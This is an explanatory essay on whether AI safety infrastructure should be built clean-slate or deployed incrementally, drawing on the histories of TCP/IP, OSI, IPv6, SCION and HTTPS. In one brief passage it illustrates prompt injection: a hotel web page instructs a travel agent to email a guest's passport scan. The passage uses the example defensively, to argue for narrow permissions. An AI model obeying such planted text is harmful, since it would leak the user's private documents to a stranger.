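# Clean-slate and incrementally deployable safety architectures for AI ecosystems

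## The choice between new designs and adoptable ones

Safety infrastructure for AI consists of the shared arrangements that limit what AI systems may do, show where their output came from and let people check their behaviour. Designers can create it from scratch on sound principles, or build something that each party adds to the systems it already runs. Engineers have faced the same choice over internet protocols for decades, and it now arises in fairly ordinary purchasing decisions.

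Suppose a company wants an AI agent, an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools and services, to arrange its staff's travel. The agent has to read calendars, book flights and charge a company card. The staff already reach most of those services through OAuth, a widely used family of standards that lets a user authorize one service to act for them at another without sharing a password. The company could extend its use of OAuth to the agent. *FusionAuth Adds OAuth Controls for Customer AI Agents* (Cyber Jack, 2026) reports that version 1.70 of the login product FusionAuth uses OAuth token exchange, in which software trades one access token for another, to limit an agent's permissions and preserve an audit record. The company could instead adopt a permission system designed for agents from the start. The names of the options are confusing at present. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better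 Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) identifies two independent proposals that are both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's is a new protocol, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth.

A new system may suit agents better, but it cannot be used at an airline that does not accept it. The extension works with services that already use OAuth, but it inherits OAuth's assumption that a person sits at a screen and clicks "allow". OAuth's own maintainers have doubts about such assumptions. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a series of meetings in September 2026 on whether they still hold when software acts with less human involvement. OAuth's working group held the meetings at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises most internet protocols. The longer the answer takes, the more a later design would have to replace, because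 enterprises are deploying agents rapidly, as Fisher (2026) noted in *Back to the Future*.

### What the terms mean

Engineers derive a clean-slate design from stated principles, without having to make it work with the systems already deployed. A design is incrementally deployable if one party can adopt it, and gain from it, before others do. During partial deployment, some parties use the new design while others still use the old one. A flag day avoids that period by setting a fixed date on which everyone must switch at once.

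People often treat clean-slate and incrementally deployable designs as opposites. But "clean-slate" describes how engineers arrived at a design, and "incrementally deployable" describes who gains from it and when, so a design can be both or neither. SSH, a protocol for controlling a distant computer over an encrypted link, replaced older commands and needed new software at both ends. It spread anyway, because an organisation that switched its own machines got the full benefit almost immediately, as Ozment and Schechter (2006) explain in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*. Inter-domain multicast, by contrast, extended the existing internet so that one stream could reach receivers on many networks. It needed support from every router between sender and receiver, and it had still not succeeded after many years when Thaler and Aboba (2008) examined it in *What Makes for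 a Successful Protocol?*

Other proposals combine the two approaches. *Architecting for Innovation* (Koponen, Shenker and colleagues) proposes redesigning the internet from scratch so that later changes could be made piecemeal. Its framework fixes three interfaces: one between networks, one between applications and the network, and one that lets a computer under attack signal the attacking machine to stop sending. Nearly everything else, including naming and addressing, may differ between networks. For AI agents, *Upgrade or Switch* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) compares upgrading the web's present naming and certificate systems with switching to registries built for agents, and includes a phased hybrid as the third option.

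### What the infrastructure has to do

In AI, this choice arises for permissions, provenance and oversight. Permission systems determine which files, accounts and tools an agent may use. One old design gives programs capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that name a resource and grant the right to use it in stated ways. Provenance systems attach verifiable information to a picture, recording or text about where it came from and how it has been changed. Oversight covers how people or other programs monitor what a model does and intervene when it goes wrong.

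Permissions matter more for agents than for ordinary software because of prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in something it reads as an instruction. For example, a hotel's web page might contain an instruction to email the guest's passport scan to a stranger. If the agent booking the trip has no permission to send passport scans, it can't send the scan even if it tries to follow the instruction.

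Many of these systems rely on public-key signatures. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, one private and one public. Software uses the private key and the message to produce a signature, which anyone with the public key can check against the message. The check fails if even one letter has changed. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed the message, but not who that holder is. A certificate is a signed statement that binds a key to a name, though it does not show that the named party is honest. A certificate authority usually issues it, and browsers and operating systems already include that authority's own public key.

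### What made earlier protocols spread

Thaler and Aboba wrote RFC 5218 for the Internet Architecture Board, the IETF's committee on long-range design. They used eight case studies to identify seven factors that help a protocol get started. Its benefits should outweigh its costs, and it should be incrementally deployable. It also helps to have free code, freedom from patents and other restrictions, an open specification, an open maintenance process and good technical design. Three more factors contribute to what they call wild success, when a protocol far outgrows its intended purpose or scale: room for extension, no hard limit on size, and sufficient protection against threats.

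They found that meeting a real need and being incrementally deployable mattered most at the start, while good design and security made little difference. They reason that attackers often take an interest in a protocol only once it has enough users to make a useful target. A protocol can therefore become widely used because it is convenient, and be hard to replace by the time it is attacked. Whether it survives then depends a good deal on how easily it can be extended. The first version of SSH had security flaws that its maintainers could fix in a later version, whereas some early online games could not cope with cheating and ultimately failed.

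Thaler and Aboba add that adoption is easiest when the organisations that must make a change are the ones that gain most from it. Multicast fell far short of this condition because network operators would have had to upgrade their routers, while application makers would have received most of the benefit. Operators who charged by bandwidth would also have sold less of it.

Eight cases, which the two describe as a sampling, cannot establish how much each factor matters. They call a protocol successful if it meets its original goals and is widely used, so their finding about security is about which protocols spread. It does not show how much damage an insecure protocol does once it has spread, which matters just as much for safety infrastructure.

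Nine years later the Board published RFC 8170, *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017), on how to get from an old protocol to a new one. The RFC says that parties can move at different times if the new mechanism works with the old one. Otherwise, someone has to choose between a flag day, when everyone switches at once, and a period of coexistence. Flag days can work where a regulator has authority over everyone involved, as when the US Federal Communications Commission required analogue television broadcasts to end by 12 June 2009. They become impractical or even impossible when there are many independent parties.

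The remaining option is for the old and new mechanisms to coexist. Everyone then has to maintain both, perhaps for many years, and the old one may keep spreading in the meantime. Coexistence also doubles the attack surface, the set of places where an attacker can try to get in. An attacker can target whichever protocol is weaker, or can mount a downgrade attack by pretending not to understand the stronger one so that the other side falls back to the weaker one.

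A gateway that translates between the two systems can ease the transition. Thaler observes that translation often works well for differences in format but almost never for differences in meaning. In the travel example, a gateway could convert "may read this calendar" from one token format to another. But if the new system also recorded the purpose of the agent's task, the gateway could not convey it to an older system that had no way to represent purpose.

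According to Thaler, a good transition plan starts from the systems people already run and explains why each party would want to switch. It sets criteria for moving from one phase to the next, measures progress, provides a fallback and informs the people affected. He warns that wishful thinking can distort the analysis of incentives. Built-in extension points also deserve some suspicion, because implementers under commercial pressure often ignore them, which causes problems when somebody later tries to use them.

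### A threshold for adoption

The question of incentives has a simple arithmetic form. In Ozment and Schechter's model, users adopt a security technology once its benefit to them exceeds its cost, and the benefit grows as others adopt. This dependence of a design's value to each user on how many others use it is a network effect. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, argue that the protocols by which AI agents reach tools and each other have it too. In a simplified, straight-line version of the model, a party adopts when

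s + b·f ≥ c

Here s is the benefit of adopting alone, b the further benefit if everyone adopts, f the share of parties already adopting and c the cost. Solving for f gives the threshold:

f* = (c − s) / b

If c = 4, s = 1 and b = 10, the threshold is 3/10, or 30%. Below that share, nobody has a reason to adopt, even though universal adoption would leave every party better off by 7. If the cost falls to 1, the threshold drops to zero because the first adopter breaks even. Let's Encrypt lowered this cost by giving websites free certificates. If c stays at 4 but the design is useless to a lone adopter (s = 0), the threshold is 40%. If c = 12, s = 1 and b = 10, the threshold is 110%, so adopting would not be worthwhile even if everyone did it.

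The formula also shows that "incremental" is a loose term. Thaler and Aboba ask only that early adopters get some benefit, meaning that s is above zero. A design with s = 1 and c = 4 meets that definition but may still go unused, because the first party to adopt it comes out ahead only if s exceeds c.

Most remedies for a stalled design change one of these quantities. Subsidies lower c. Bundling the design with something people already want raises s. A mandate that covers only some parties, such as government agencies, can raise f past the threshold, after which the rest adopt the design voluntarily. A group of firms can do the same by agreeing to adopt it together.

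The percentages illustrate the mechanism and shouldn't be read as forecasts. Ozment and Schechter mostly draw the benefit as a logarithmic curve, which climbs fast and then flattens, and the threshold is sensitive to how sharply the curve bends. With s = 0, b = 10 and c = 4, their formula puts the threshold near 0.24%. If every quantity is ten times smaller, so that b = 1 and c = 0.4, the threshold is 29%. The straight line gives 40% in both cases.

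Differences between parties can matter even more. In the general form of Ozment and Schechter's model, each user has their own cost and a benefit that depends on which other users have joined. With five parties, s = 1 and b = 10, if each party faces a cost of 5, the threshold is 40% and nobody starts. If the costs are instead 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which have the same average, the party with the lowest cost breaks even alone and joins. This raises the next party's benefit to 3, so it joins too, and so on until all five have joined. A designer may therefore do better to find one party with an unusually low cost than to reduce everyone's cost slightly.

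The formula also has no term for law. A fine for staying out would work like an addition to s, and in the 30% example a fine of 3 would be enough to get the first party to join.

It also leaves out attackers, which is a serious omission for a security technology. If Bob's mail program checks signatures and an unsigned message arrives in Alice's name, the message is a forgery if Alice signs all her mail, but may well be genuine if she has never adopted signatures. Unless Bob has a secure way to find out which, he must either accept unsigned mail and lose most of the protection, or reject it and cut himself off from everyone who has not adopted. Someone viewing an unlabelled photograph faces the same problem. Ozment and Schechter treat rejecting unsigned mail as an extra cost, which shrinks as adoption grows. If this cost is k·(1 − f), the threshold becomes (c + k − s)/(b + k). With k = 5,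 the threshold in the first example rises from 30% to 53%.

### The case for each side

The networking researchers Jennifer Rexford and Constantine Dovrolis debated the two approaches in 2010, in a discussion of the internet's future. Rexford defended clean-slate research, arguing that many of the internet's problems stem from its earliest design decisions and may have no solution without fundamental change. Her main example was identity. Internet addresses, domain names and email senders are all easy to forge, and stronger notions of identity are hard to add to an architecture designed without them.

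Until every party adopts a retrofit, meaning a security feature added to a system already in use, those that have adopted it usually have to keep accepting the old method, which attackers can also use. The travel company may give its agent a token with narrow permissions, but a service that still accepts an employee's broad token will also accept it from an agent that gets hold of one. Bucknall and colleagues add that once people are used to the price of an insecure product, they become less willing to pay extra for a secure one. They fear that agent protocols will build up a security deficit in this way.

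Raskar and colleagues make a different argument for new foundations. They say the web's methods for cancelling a certificate are too slow for agents that appear, move and vanish within seconds. The strength of this argument depends on whether agents arrive in the trillions and need their own certificates, as Raskar and colleagues expect. An agent that acts under its owner's existing identity puts far less strain on the system.

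Constantine Dovrolis replied that a design has to replace the present one to have any effect, and that being better is not enough to make that happen. He listed many clean-slate and hard-to-deploy protocols that had seen little use, including several that engineers had built and tested years before. Testbeds can show whether a design works, but not whether anyone will pay to switch to it. Dovrolis also doubted promises of a secure future internet, since a new architecture would probably contain more bugs than one that engineers had been debugging for thirty years.

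Some items on his list have held up better than others. The list included IPv6, the successor to the internet's original addressing protocol, and Raskar and colleagues put its share of traffic at about 44% in 2025. Slow adoption in one decade therefore does not prove failure, though people who rely on a safety measure are unprotected until it is adopted. Rexford allowed that some clean-slate designs may have an incremental path to deployment, so the two positions are closer on this point than they sound.

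When a stronger design is harder to adopt, the better choice depends largely on the attacker. Against accidents and indiscriminate attacks, coverage matters as much as strength. A measure that protects half of all users and stops half of the incidents among them prevents a quarter of the harm, while a near-perfect measure with 1% of users prevents about 1%. Strength matters more against a determined attacker, who can keep trying. If a defence stops half of all attempts, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has a 97% chance of getting through at least once.

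## Replacing the internet's core protocols

The US Defense Department imposed the internet's core protocols on a flag day in 1983, replacing an earlier set. Since then, governments have tried to replace them by mandate, engineers have designed a direct successor, and researchers have started again from scratch. The 1983 protocols are still in use everywhere, though some of the newer designs are now used alongside them.

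### The flag day of 1983

ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, opened the ARPANET in 1969. It was the first network to send data in separate blocks, or packets, which special switching computers passed along. Users' computers, known as hosts, communicated through the Network Control Program (NCP), whose designers had assumed a single network. An NCP address identified an output line on the ARPANET and could not specify a machine on another network. NCP also treated a missing packet as a sign that something had broken. Telepolis' *Celebrating the Birthday of the Internet* recounts that this made NCP unsuitable for the radio and satellite networks Robert Kahn was planning, where a tunnel or a jammed signal could cause packet loss at any time. Kahn and Vint Cerf designed a replacement that became two protocols. IP handles addressing and moves packets between networks, while TCP puts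 them back in order and resends any that go missing.

A host that used only TCP/IP could not communicate directly with one that used only NCP, so the first users to switch completely would have lost contact with most of the people they wanted to reach. The Defense Department dealt with this by ordering all its networks to adopt the new protocols. In the *ARPANET Newsletter*, Major Joseph Haughney of the Defense Communications Agency, which ran the ARPANET, told the network's local contacts about the requirement and advised them to start budgeting for the software (Haughney, 1980).

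*NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) set 1 January 1983 as the date for a complete switch from NCP to TCP. Each organisation was to start work on its own hosts by January 1982, and most hosts would run both protocols for a while. A few relay hosts would connect the remaining NCP-only and TCP-only machines. Relaying was clumsy because a user fetching a file had to log in to the relay, copy the file there, and then copy it to their own machine.

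Jon Postel estimated the demand for relaying by multiplying the number of NCP-only hosts by the number of TCP-only hosts. An even split of 200 hosts would have given 100 × 100 = 10,000. His forecast peaked at 85 × 45 = 3,825 in September 1982, because he expected another 100 hosts to be running both protocols by then and to need no relay. He called the estimate speculative, but it explains why the plan for a flag day included a year of coexistence.

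In November 1981, Postel wrote that a simple change to the network's switching computers could force hosts to stop using NCP, which some people had claimed no technical measure could do. Living Internet's *TCP/IP Internet Protocol* reproduces his message. NCP traffic between hosts used a particular channel number, so the switching computers could recognise it, reject it and tell the sender that the connection was "administratively prohibited". Later issues of Haughney's newsletter announced rehearsals of four hours on 1 October 1982 and of a full day on 15 November, 13 December and 14 December. During these tests, anyone with an NCP-only host could not use the network.

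Andrew Malis, who wrote the filter, spent New Year's Day in the network's operations centre turning off NCP for one host after another and taking calls from unhappy site managers. He described the day in a message that Cerf (2020) quotes in *Question*. Managers who still needed NCP could apply for a temporary exemption by giving their reasons and a conversion schedule. By 13 January the agency had published a list of 44 exempt addresses, including a machine at the information centre that had been sending out the warnings. All but one of the addresses had a cutover date, the latest being 1 May. In *Question*, McKenzie (2020) dates the end of the conversion to June 1983.

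Accounts of the number of hosts range from a couple of hundred to 400, partly because they count different things. BTW Media's *The flag day that changed authority governance after TCP/IP cutover* divides the 328 entries in the host table of a 1 February 1983 survey into 200 on the ARPANET and 128 on other networks connected to it. Westine, Smallberg and Postel (1983) give the results of twelve such surveys in *Summary of Smallberg Surveys*. The share of listed hosts that accepted a remote login over TCP rose from 30% on 28 December to 48% a week later and 56% by 22 February. They thought it could reach 89% at most, since some machines did not offer the service. The deadline therefore produced a sudden jump, but many hosts apparently missed it.

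The internet has not had another flag day for its core protocols. InternetNews' *30 Years of TCP/IP Dominance Began with a Deadline* attributes this to the internet's size. Cerf (1993), in *How the Internet Came to Be*, counted over 1.3 million computers on more than 10,000 networks by January 1993. The 44 exemptions of 1983 amounted to about a fifth of the ARPANET's addresses, and the same proportion of 1.3 million computers would have meant nearly 300,000 exemption requests.

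But size alone does not rule out a flag day, as the end of analogue television in the United States showed. The greater obstacle is that nobody can order one. Even in 1983, the agency could block NCP only on its own switches and had no such control over many of the other networks in the host table. TCP/IP then made it easy for independently run networks to join, and as more joined, any one authority became less able to impose a successor in the same way.

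### OSI: mandates without a switch-off

For much of the 1980s, governments expected Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) to replace TCP/IP. The International Organization for Standardization began work on this set of protocols in 1977. OSI divided communication into seven layers, from physical cables up to applications such as email, with separate standards for each. By the mid-1980s, the main computer makers, the telephone companies and the European Community supported it. IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* reports that in 1985 the US National Research Council recommended that the Defense Department itself move from TCP/IP to OSI.

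The US government then made OSI compulsory for its own agencies, adopting the rule in February 1989 and enforcing it from August 1990, according to *GOSIP Overview*. But the rule covered only purchases of new equipment and major upgrades. An agency could buy OSI products to comply and keep using TCP/IP, because nobody was going to disconnect it. The government dropped the requirement in May 1995, in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) by NIST, the US standards agency.

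OSI's openness to every interested party slowed it down. Each standard had to go through four formal stages, and delegates argued over details as small as "will comply" versus "should comply". Computer engineers wanted each packet to travel independently, while telephone engineers wanted a fixed path for each conversation. The committees put both options into the standard, which made it larger and harder to implement. Meanwhile, the internet's engineers expected proposals to come with working software. Bucknall and colleagues note that by the early 1990s many OSI committees were coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP.

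Cost also favored TCP/IP. ARPA had paid for TCP/IP software in widely used operating systems, including Berkeley's version of Unix, and anyone could implement the protocols for free. Equipment makers had to buy OSI's standards on paper, one copy at a time. An IBM engineer who lived through the change told IEEE Spectrum that OSI was more complete but expensive, while TCP/IP was free and users only had to load it.

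Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, thinks that accounts like this one dwell too much on committees and too little on TCP/IP's head start. Network effects favoured TCP/IP because it already had the users. The two explanations are compatible, since each year of delay to OSI's standards lengthened that lead. It is hard to say whether OSI would have won if its standards had been ready in 1983. Its history shows that buying power is less effective than control of the network in getting users to change protocols. The Defense Communications Agency could make NCP useless on a chosen day, but the purchasing rule left TCP/IP as useful as before.

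Parts of OSI survived. Bucknall and colleagues point out that internet security certificates still follow X.509, a standard derived from OSI. In 1992 the internet's leaders proposed replacing IP with an OSI protocol, and the engineers revolted. IEEE Spectrum describes the revolt as hostility to OSI. In *OSI*, Crocker (2013), who was on one of the steering committees at the time, disagrees. He says the protocol had a reasonable chance, and that people were angry because the leaders chose it before the community had finished comparing the candidates.

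### IPv6 and the shortage of addresses

The engineers needed a replacement because IP was going to run out of addresses. IPv4, the version in use since 1983, has 32-bit addresses, which allow about 4.3 billion of them. Its successor, IPv6, has 128-bit addresses, which allow about 3.4 × 10^38. The IETF published the first IPv6 specification in December 1995, a revised one in December 1998 and the full Internet Standard in July 2017.

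IPv6 changes the header, the block of information that routers read at the front of each packet. An IPv4 header is at least 20 bytes long, of which the sender's and receiver's addresses take up 8. An IPv6 header is always 40 bytes, including 32 bytes of addresses, so the other fields shrank from at least 12 bytes to 8. The designers removed the checksum, an error-detecting number that every IPv4 router had to recalculate. They also moved optional features into separate headers and stopped routers from splitting packets too large for the next link.

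These changes simplify the header, but an IPv4-only machine can't read it. Even without them, the longer address would be a problem. Suppose someone uses a machine with only an IPv6 address to load a page from an IPv4-only web server. The server can reply only to a 32-bit address, which the machine doesn't have. The designers could hardly have avoided this problem, because no format can fit every 128-bit address into a 32-bit field.

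The original plan was for each machine to run both versions, which is called dual stack. A dual-stack laptop uses IPv6 when the other side supports it and IPv4 otherwise. Dual stack is safe to adopt because no machine loses contact with any other. However, each dual-stack machine still needs an IPv4 address, so dual stack does not relieve the shortage until almost everyone has moved to IPv6. It also widens the attack surface, as coexistence usually does. If network staff block a service in the IPv4 firewall but forget the IPv6 one, an attacker can still reach the service over IPv6.

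Network address translation (NAT), described in 1994, relieved the shortage much sooner. A home router with NAT gives each device a private address that works only inside the house. When a laptop sends a packet out, the router replaces the private address with its own public one, picks a port number (a 16-bit label for the connection) and records the private address and port number in a table. When a reply comes back to that port, the router looks up the laptop's address and forwards the packet. There are 65,536 port numbers, so one public address can serve a whole household. With larger equipment, an internet provider can share one public address among many customers.

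NAT weakened the main reason for adopting IPv6. A company short of addresses could install NAT without waiting for anyone else and get the full benefit the same day. In the adoption threshold model, NAT reduced the benefit of IPv6 while leaving its cost about the same. Dovrolis cited NAT as an example of the evolutionary approach that the world had adopted instead of cleaner designs.

Sharing addresses through NAT usually prevents outside computers from opening connections to a customer's computer unless someone has configured the router to allow it, which complicates video calls, games and home servers. A website that blocks an abusive user's address may also block hundreds of innocent customers. Because these problems fall mostly on application developers and users, while providers save money, providers had limited reason to adopt IPv6 quickly.

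Mobile carriers had a stronger reason to adopt IPv6. The largest block of private IPv4 addresses holds about 16.8 million, and a big carrier has more phones than that. Carriers also control the network between the phone and the internet, and have considerable influence over the phones they sell. T-Mobile in the United States was early to give phones only IPv6 addresses and use translation to reach the rest of the internet. In India, Reliance Jio launched its 4G network with IPv6 in 2016.

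The translation works because an IPv4 address fits inside an IPv6 one. When a phone looks up a site that has only an IPv4 address, the carrier's name server returns an IPv6 address with the IPv4 address in its last 32 bits. The phone sends its packet to that address, and a gateway extracts the IPv4 address and forwards the packet over IPv4. The gateway keeps a table of connections, as a NAT router does, so that it can send replies back to the right phone. Some apps have IPv4 addresses written into their code, and for these the phone runs a small translator. Apple addressed the same problem by requiring apps in its store, from June 2016, to work on IPv6-only networks.

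IPv6 carried only about 1% of internet traffic in 2013, according to IEEE Spectrum. Ford (2026) reports in *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* that 50.10% of Google's users reached its services over IPv6 on 28 March 2026, the first time the figure had passed half. Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services matching IPv4* gives a lower share of users, 43%, from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry. Bush (2026) objects in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* that Google's figure mostly reflects people watching YouTube, and that IPv6 accounts for only about 10% of traffic at the large Seattle exchange, where networks pass data to one another. One exchange may not be typical either. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) adds that a worldwide figure hides great differences between places.

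IPv6 was specified in 1998, and it took more than 27 years to reach about half of Google's users. A business still can't switch off IPv4 without losing a large part of its audience. In the meantime, NAT and translation between IPv4 and IPv6 have allowed the internet to keep growing.

### The clean-slate programmes

By the mid-2000s, this kind of experience had convinced many researchers to stop planning around deployment, at least for a while. In 2006 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) started Future Internet Design (FIND), a programme that funded research on what a global network should look like in about 15 years if its designers could start again. The NSF also funded GENI, a shared set of computers and network equipment across the United States. Researchers could reserve a "slice" of GENI and run their own network design on it, separately from everyone else's. Stanford University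 also ran a Clean Slate programme until 2012.

In 2010, Rexford and Dovrolis debated whether clean-slate internet design was a good use of researchers' time. Rexford's best argument may be that such work is valuable even if nobody deploys the result. She compared networking to the building of medieval cathedrals, many of which collapsed because their builders had no science of structures. She wrote that networking courses mostly described existing protocols because the field had few general principles to teach. Designing without the constraints of today's internet could help researchers find those principles and show which parts of the internet should stay as they are.

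She gave mobility as an example. Routers use a machine's IP address to work out roughly where it is connected, so they do not need a separate entry for every machine in the world. When a phone moves to another network, its address no longer matches its location. Fixing this properly may require a new relationship between a machine's name, its address and the route to it, which is difficult to add piece by piece.

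Dovrolis replied with an economic argument that a rival technology can overcome network effects and switching costs only if it offers a valuable service that people cannot get from the existing technology, even indirectly. He said that nobody had yet named such a service for a clean-slate internet. He also argued that IP's slow pace of change was not a fault, because its stability allows new kinds of link, such as Wi-Fi, to appear below it and new applications to appear above it.

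Dovrolis suggested that researchers run a real internet provider instead. Universities could send part of their traffic over it for free in return for accepting experiments. He thought the early ARPANET had succeeded because people used it for their daily work while researchers experimented on it.

His test for a new technology is a good one, but he applied it only to the internet as a whole, where a newcomer has to persuade everybody. A single organisation may have both a problem that the existing technology solves badly and the power to change its own network. Two designs from the clean-slate period spread through such organisations.

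### OpenFlow inside single organisations

In a traditional network, each switch or router separately calculates where to send packets, using messages exchanged with its neighbours. An administrator who wants different behaviour has to adjust the settings on many devices without being sure that the combination will work. Rexford saw this distributed control as one of the internet's basic problems.

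OpenFlow, which came out of work at Stanford and other universities in 2008, moves decisions about how to handle packets to a central program called a controller. Each switch keeps a table of rules, each with a pattern and an action. For example, one rule might match all packets from the accounts department to the payroll server and send them out through port 7. Another might drop everything else addressed to that server. When a packet matches no rule, the switch can send it to the controller, which decides what to do and installs a new rule for the packets that follow.

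The design was radical but meant to be easy to adopt. Many commercial switches already had suitable tables, so manufacturers could often add OpenFlow through a software update. A university could use it for experimental traffic without affecting ordinary traffic on the same switch. Rexford noted in 2010 that several companies, data centres and backbone networks were already deploying it.

The best-known example is Google, which used OpenFlow on the private network connecting its data centres around the world and reported in 2013 that the links there averaged about 70% of capacity. Operators of long-distance networks typically aimed for 30 to 40%, leaving the rest spare in case of failures. Google could run its links fuller because it also controlled the applications, so the controller could slow bulk copies between data centres when a link failed. An ordinary internet provider cannot do this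 to its customers. Google continued to use standard routing protocols at the edge of its network, so the networks it connected to did not have to change.

OpenFlow did not spread between organisations in the same way. A controller needs authority over the switches it programs, and no internet provider would give that authority to a competitor. Many operators have since moved from OpenFlow to other interfaces while keeping the central controller. Google had a similar advantage with QUIC, a newer transport protocol, which it could test alone because it owned both a popular browser and the websites at the other end.

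### SCION and the Swiss banks

SCION is more ambitious because it redesigns routing between organisations. Adrian Perrig and colleagues began it at Carnegie Mellon University and continued at ETH Zurich. On today's internet, each network announces which addresses it can reach, and its neighbours mostly accept this without checking, so a false announcement can send traffic to the wrong place. RPKI, a retrofit that lets networks check who may announce an address, blocks some of these errors but leaves the basic method in place.

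SCION groups networks into isolation domains, such as the networks of one country or industry. The members of a domain agree on whose keys they trust, so a compromised authority elsewhere cannot forge certificates for them. Networks send out signed messages that record possible paths, and each network adds a short cryptographic code to its own step. A sender collects these messages, chooses a path and writes it into the packet with the codes. Each network's routers check that network's code when the packet arrives. An attacker in another part of the world cannot divert the packet with a false announcement, because the routers follow the path in the packet.

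Participants can adopt SCION without replacing their whole network. A provider installs SCION routers at its borders and carries SCION packets between them inside ordinary IP packets, over its existing equipment. A customer can install a gateway that wraps normal IP traffic in SCION packets, to be unwrapped at the other end, so office computers and banking software need no changes. Between providers, the packets cross direct links that do not depend on the internet's usual routing. If they crossed the ordinary internet instead, an attacker could still use existing methods to divert or block them.

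SCION's most important deployment is the Secure Swiss Finance Network. The Swiss National Bank and SIX, the company that runs much of the country's financial infrastructure, launched it in 2021. Banks use it to reach the Swiss interbank payment system, and had moved to it from an older private network, Finance IPNet, by 2024. Several competing providers, including Swisscom and Sunrise, supply the connections, so if one fails, a bank's gateway can switch to a path through another. Swiss healthcare organisations also have a SCION network, and a research network called SCIERA connects universities on several continents.

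The banks had advantages that the wider internet lacks. They were few enough to move in stages, and all needed access to the same payment system. The system's operators could set a date for leaving the old network, much as the Defense Communications Agency had in 1983. The banks also had a strong interest in connections that stay up during an attack, and could pay for them. A bank would have gained little by joining alone, but it could be confident that the others would join too.

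Deployment there provides less evidence about whether SCION could spread to the public internet. A household that buys a SCION connection today can reach few additional services, and most websites have no customers asking for it. The protection also ends at the gateway, so a customer who logs in to one of these banks from an ordinary home connection still reaches it over the internet's old routing system, where a false announcement can divert their traffic.

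## TLS: how encryption spread across the web

An attacker who diverts such a customer's traffic still can't normally read it or impersonate the bank. The customer's browser and the bank's website communicate through Transport Layer Security (TLS), a protocol that encrypts the data and lets the browser check whose server it has reached. Web pages travel by the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP), which has no encryption of its own. TLS was added later, and HTTP inside a TLS connection is called HTTPS. Nearly every page people load in Google's Chrome browser now arrives over HTTPS, but for the web's first two decades most pages did not.

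### How a connection works

In TLS 1.3, the current version, the browser starts by sending the server a list of the TLS versions and encryption methods it supports, the name of the website it is connecting to, and a public number that it has just calculated from a private one. The server picks a version and a method from the list and replies with its own public number. Each side then combines its private number with the other's public number, and both get the same secret.

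A toy version of this key agreement uses powers of 5 and keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The browser picks the private number 6 and sends 5^6 mod 23 = 8. The server picks 15 and sends 5^15 mod 23 = 19. The browser then works out 19^6 mod 23, the server works out 8^15 mod 23, and both get 2. An eavesdropper sees the 8 and the 19 but needs the 6 or the 15 to work out the 2. Anyone could find those private numbers by trial and error here, but no ordinary computer could do so with numbers as large as those used in practice.

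The shared secret does not show who is at the other end, so an attacker sitting between the browser and the server could run one exchange with each. To prevent this, the server also sends its certificate, along with a signature over all the messages so far. The browser checks that the certificate names the right site and comes from an authority it trusts, and that the signature matches the key in the certificate. Because the signature also covers the browser's offer, an attacker can't remove the stronger methods from it without being detected. After a final check, both sides encrypt everything they send with keys derived from the secret. An observer can still see which server the browser contacted, and usually the site's name.

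### Why one site could start alone

Netscape released the first public version of the protocol, then called Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), in 1995. It built SSL into its popular browser and sold server software that supported it. A shop that bought the software and a certificate could immediately offer encrypted checkout to every customer using Netscape's browser, whether or not other shops did the same. Browser makers had to add support first, and Netscape had a good reason to do so because it hoped to sell software for online commerce.

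An online shop benefited greatly from adopting TLS even if no other site did. For most other sites, the benefit of adopting alone was too small to justify the expense and effort. Owners had to pay for a certificate and renew it regularly, and Bucknall and colleagues cite research that found the set-up too complex even for experts.

Some sites also depended more on other companies than a shop did. A newspaper that switched to HTTPS could lose revenue if its advertising networks had not switched, because browsers block insecure scripts on a secure page. Hosting companies often put hundreds of sites on one IPv4 address. The server could not select the right site's certificate until browsers began including the site's name in their opening message, which Internet Explorer on Windows XP never did.

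The IETF took over SSL, renamed it TLS and published it in 1999, with a standard for HTTPS the following year. For a long time it was used mainly for payments, where the card industry's rules required it. Many sites encrypted the login page and then went back to HTTP. In 2010 a free browser add-on called Firesheep showed how little this protected users by letting anyone on a café's open Wi-Fi copy the login tokens of people nearby and take over their Facebook accounts.

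*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) puts the HTTPS share of Chrome page loads at 30–45% in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020. Adoption looks lower when counted by site instead of page load. According to Bucknall and colleagues, half of the most popular sites still used HTTP by default in 2017, and most smaller ones did not support HTTPS at all.

### What drove the rise after 2015

Bucknall and colleagues attribute the spread of encryption to free certificates from Let's Encrypt, browser warnings and a US government order. They do not estimate how much each contributed, and no experiment isolates their effects, because all three arrived within about three years. But the dates and the kinds of site that switched to encryption help narrow down how much each mattered.

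Let's Encrypt is a nonprofit certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free, and it automated most of the work of getting one. A program on the web server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a random string. The program posts the string at an agreed place on the site, and Let's Encrypt checks for it there to confirm that the applicant controls the site. Certificates originally lasted 90 days, and the program renewed them automatically. By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had more valid certificates in use than all other browser-trusted authorities combined. Cloudflare (2026), which carries traffic for many websites, had also offered its customers free certificates since 2014.

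The biggest sites could always afford a certificate, so price can't explain why they switched to HTTPS. Google counted 37 of the top 100 sites using HTTPS by default in October 2016 and 71 a year later. These sites faced other pressures. In 2014 Google had begun to favour HTTPS slightly in its search rankings. Browsers supported HTTP/2, a faster version of HTTP, only over TLS, so site owners who wanted the extra speed had to use encryption. In September 2016 Google announced that Chrome would start labelling HTTP pages "Not secure".

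Chrome's "Not secure" label appeared on HTTP pages with password or card fields in January 2017 and on all HTTP pages in July 2018. Over 68% of Chrome traffic on Android already used HTTPS by February 2018, which means much of the switch happened before the label covered all HTTP pages. The label may still have contributed, because site owners had almost two years' notice of it.

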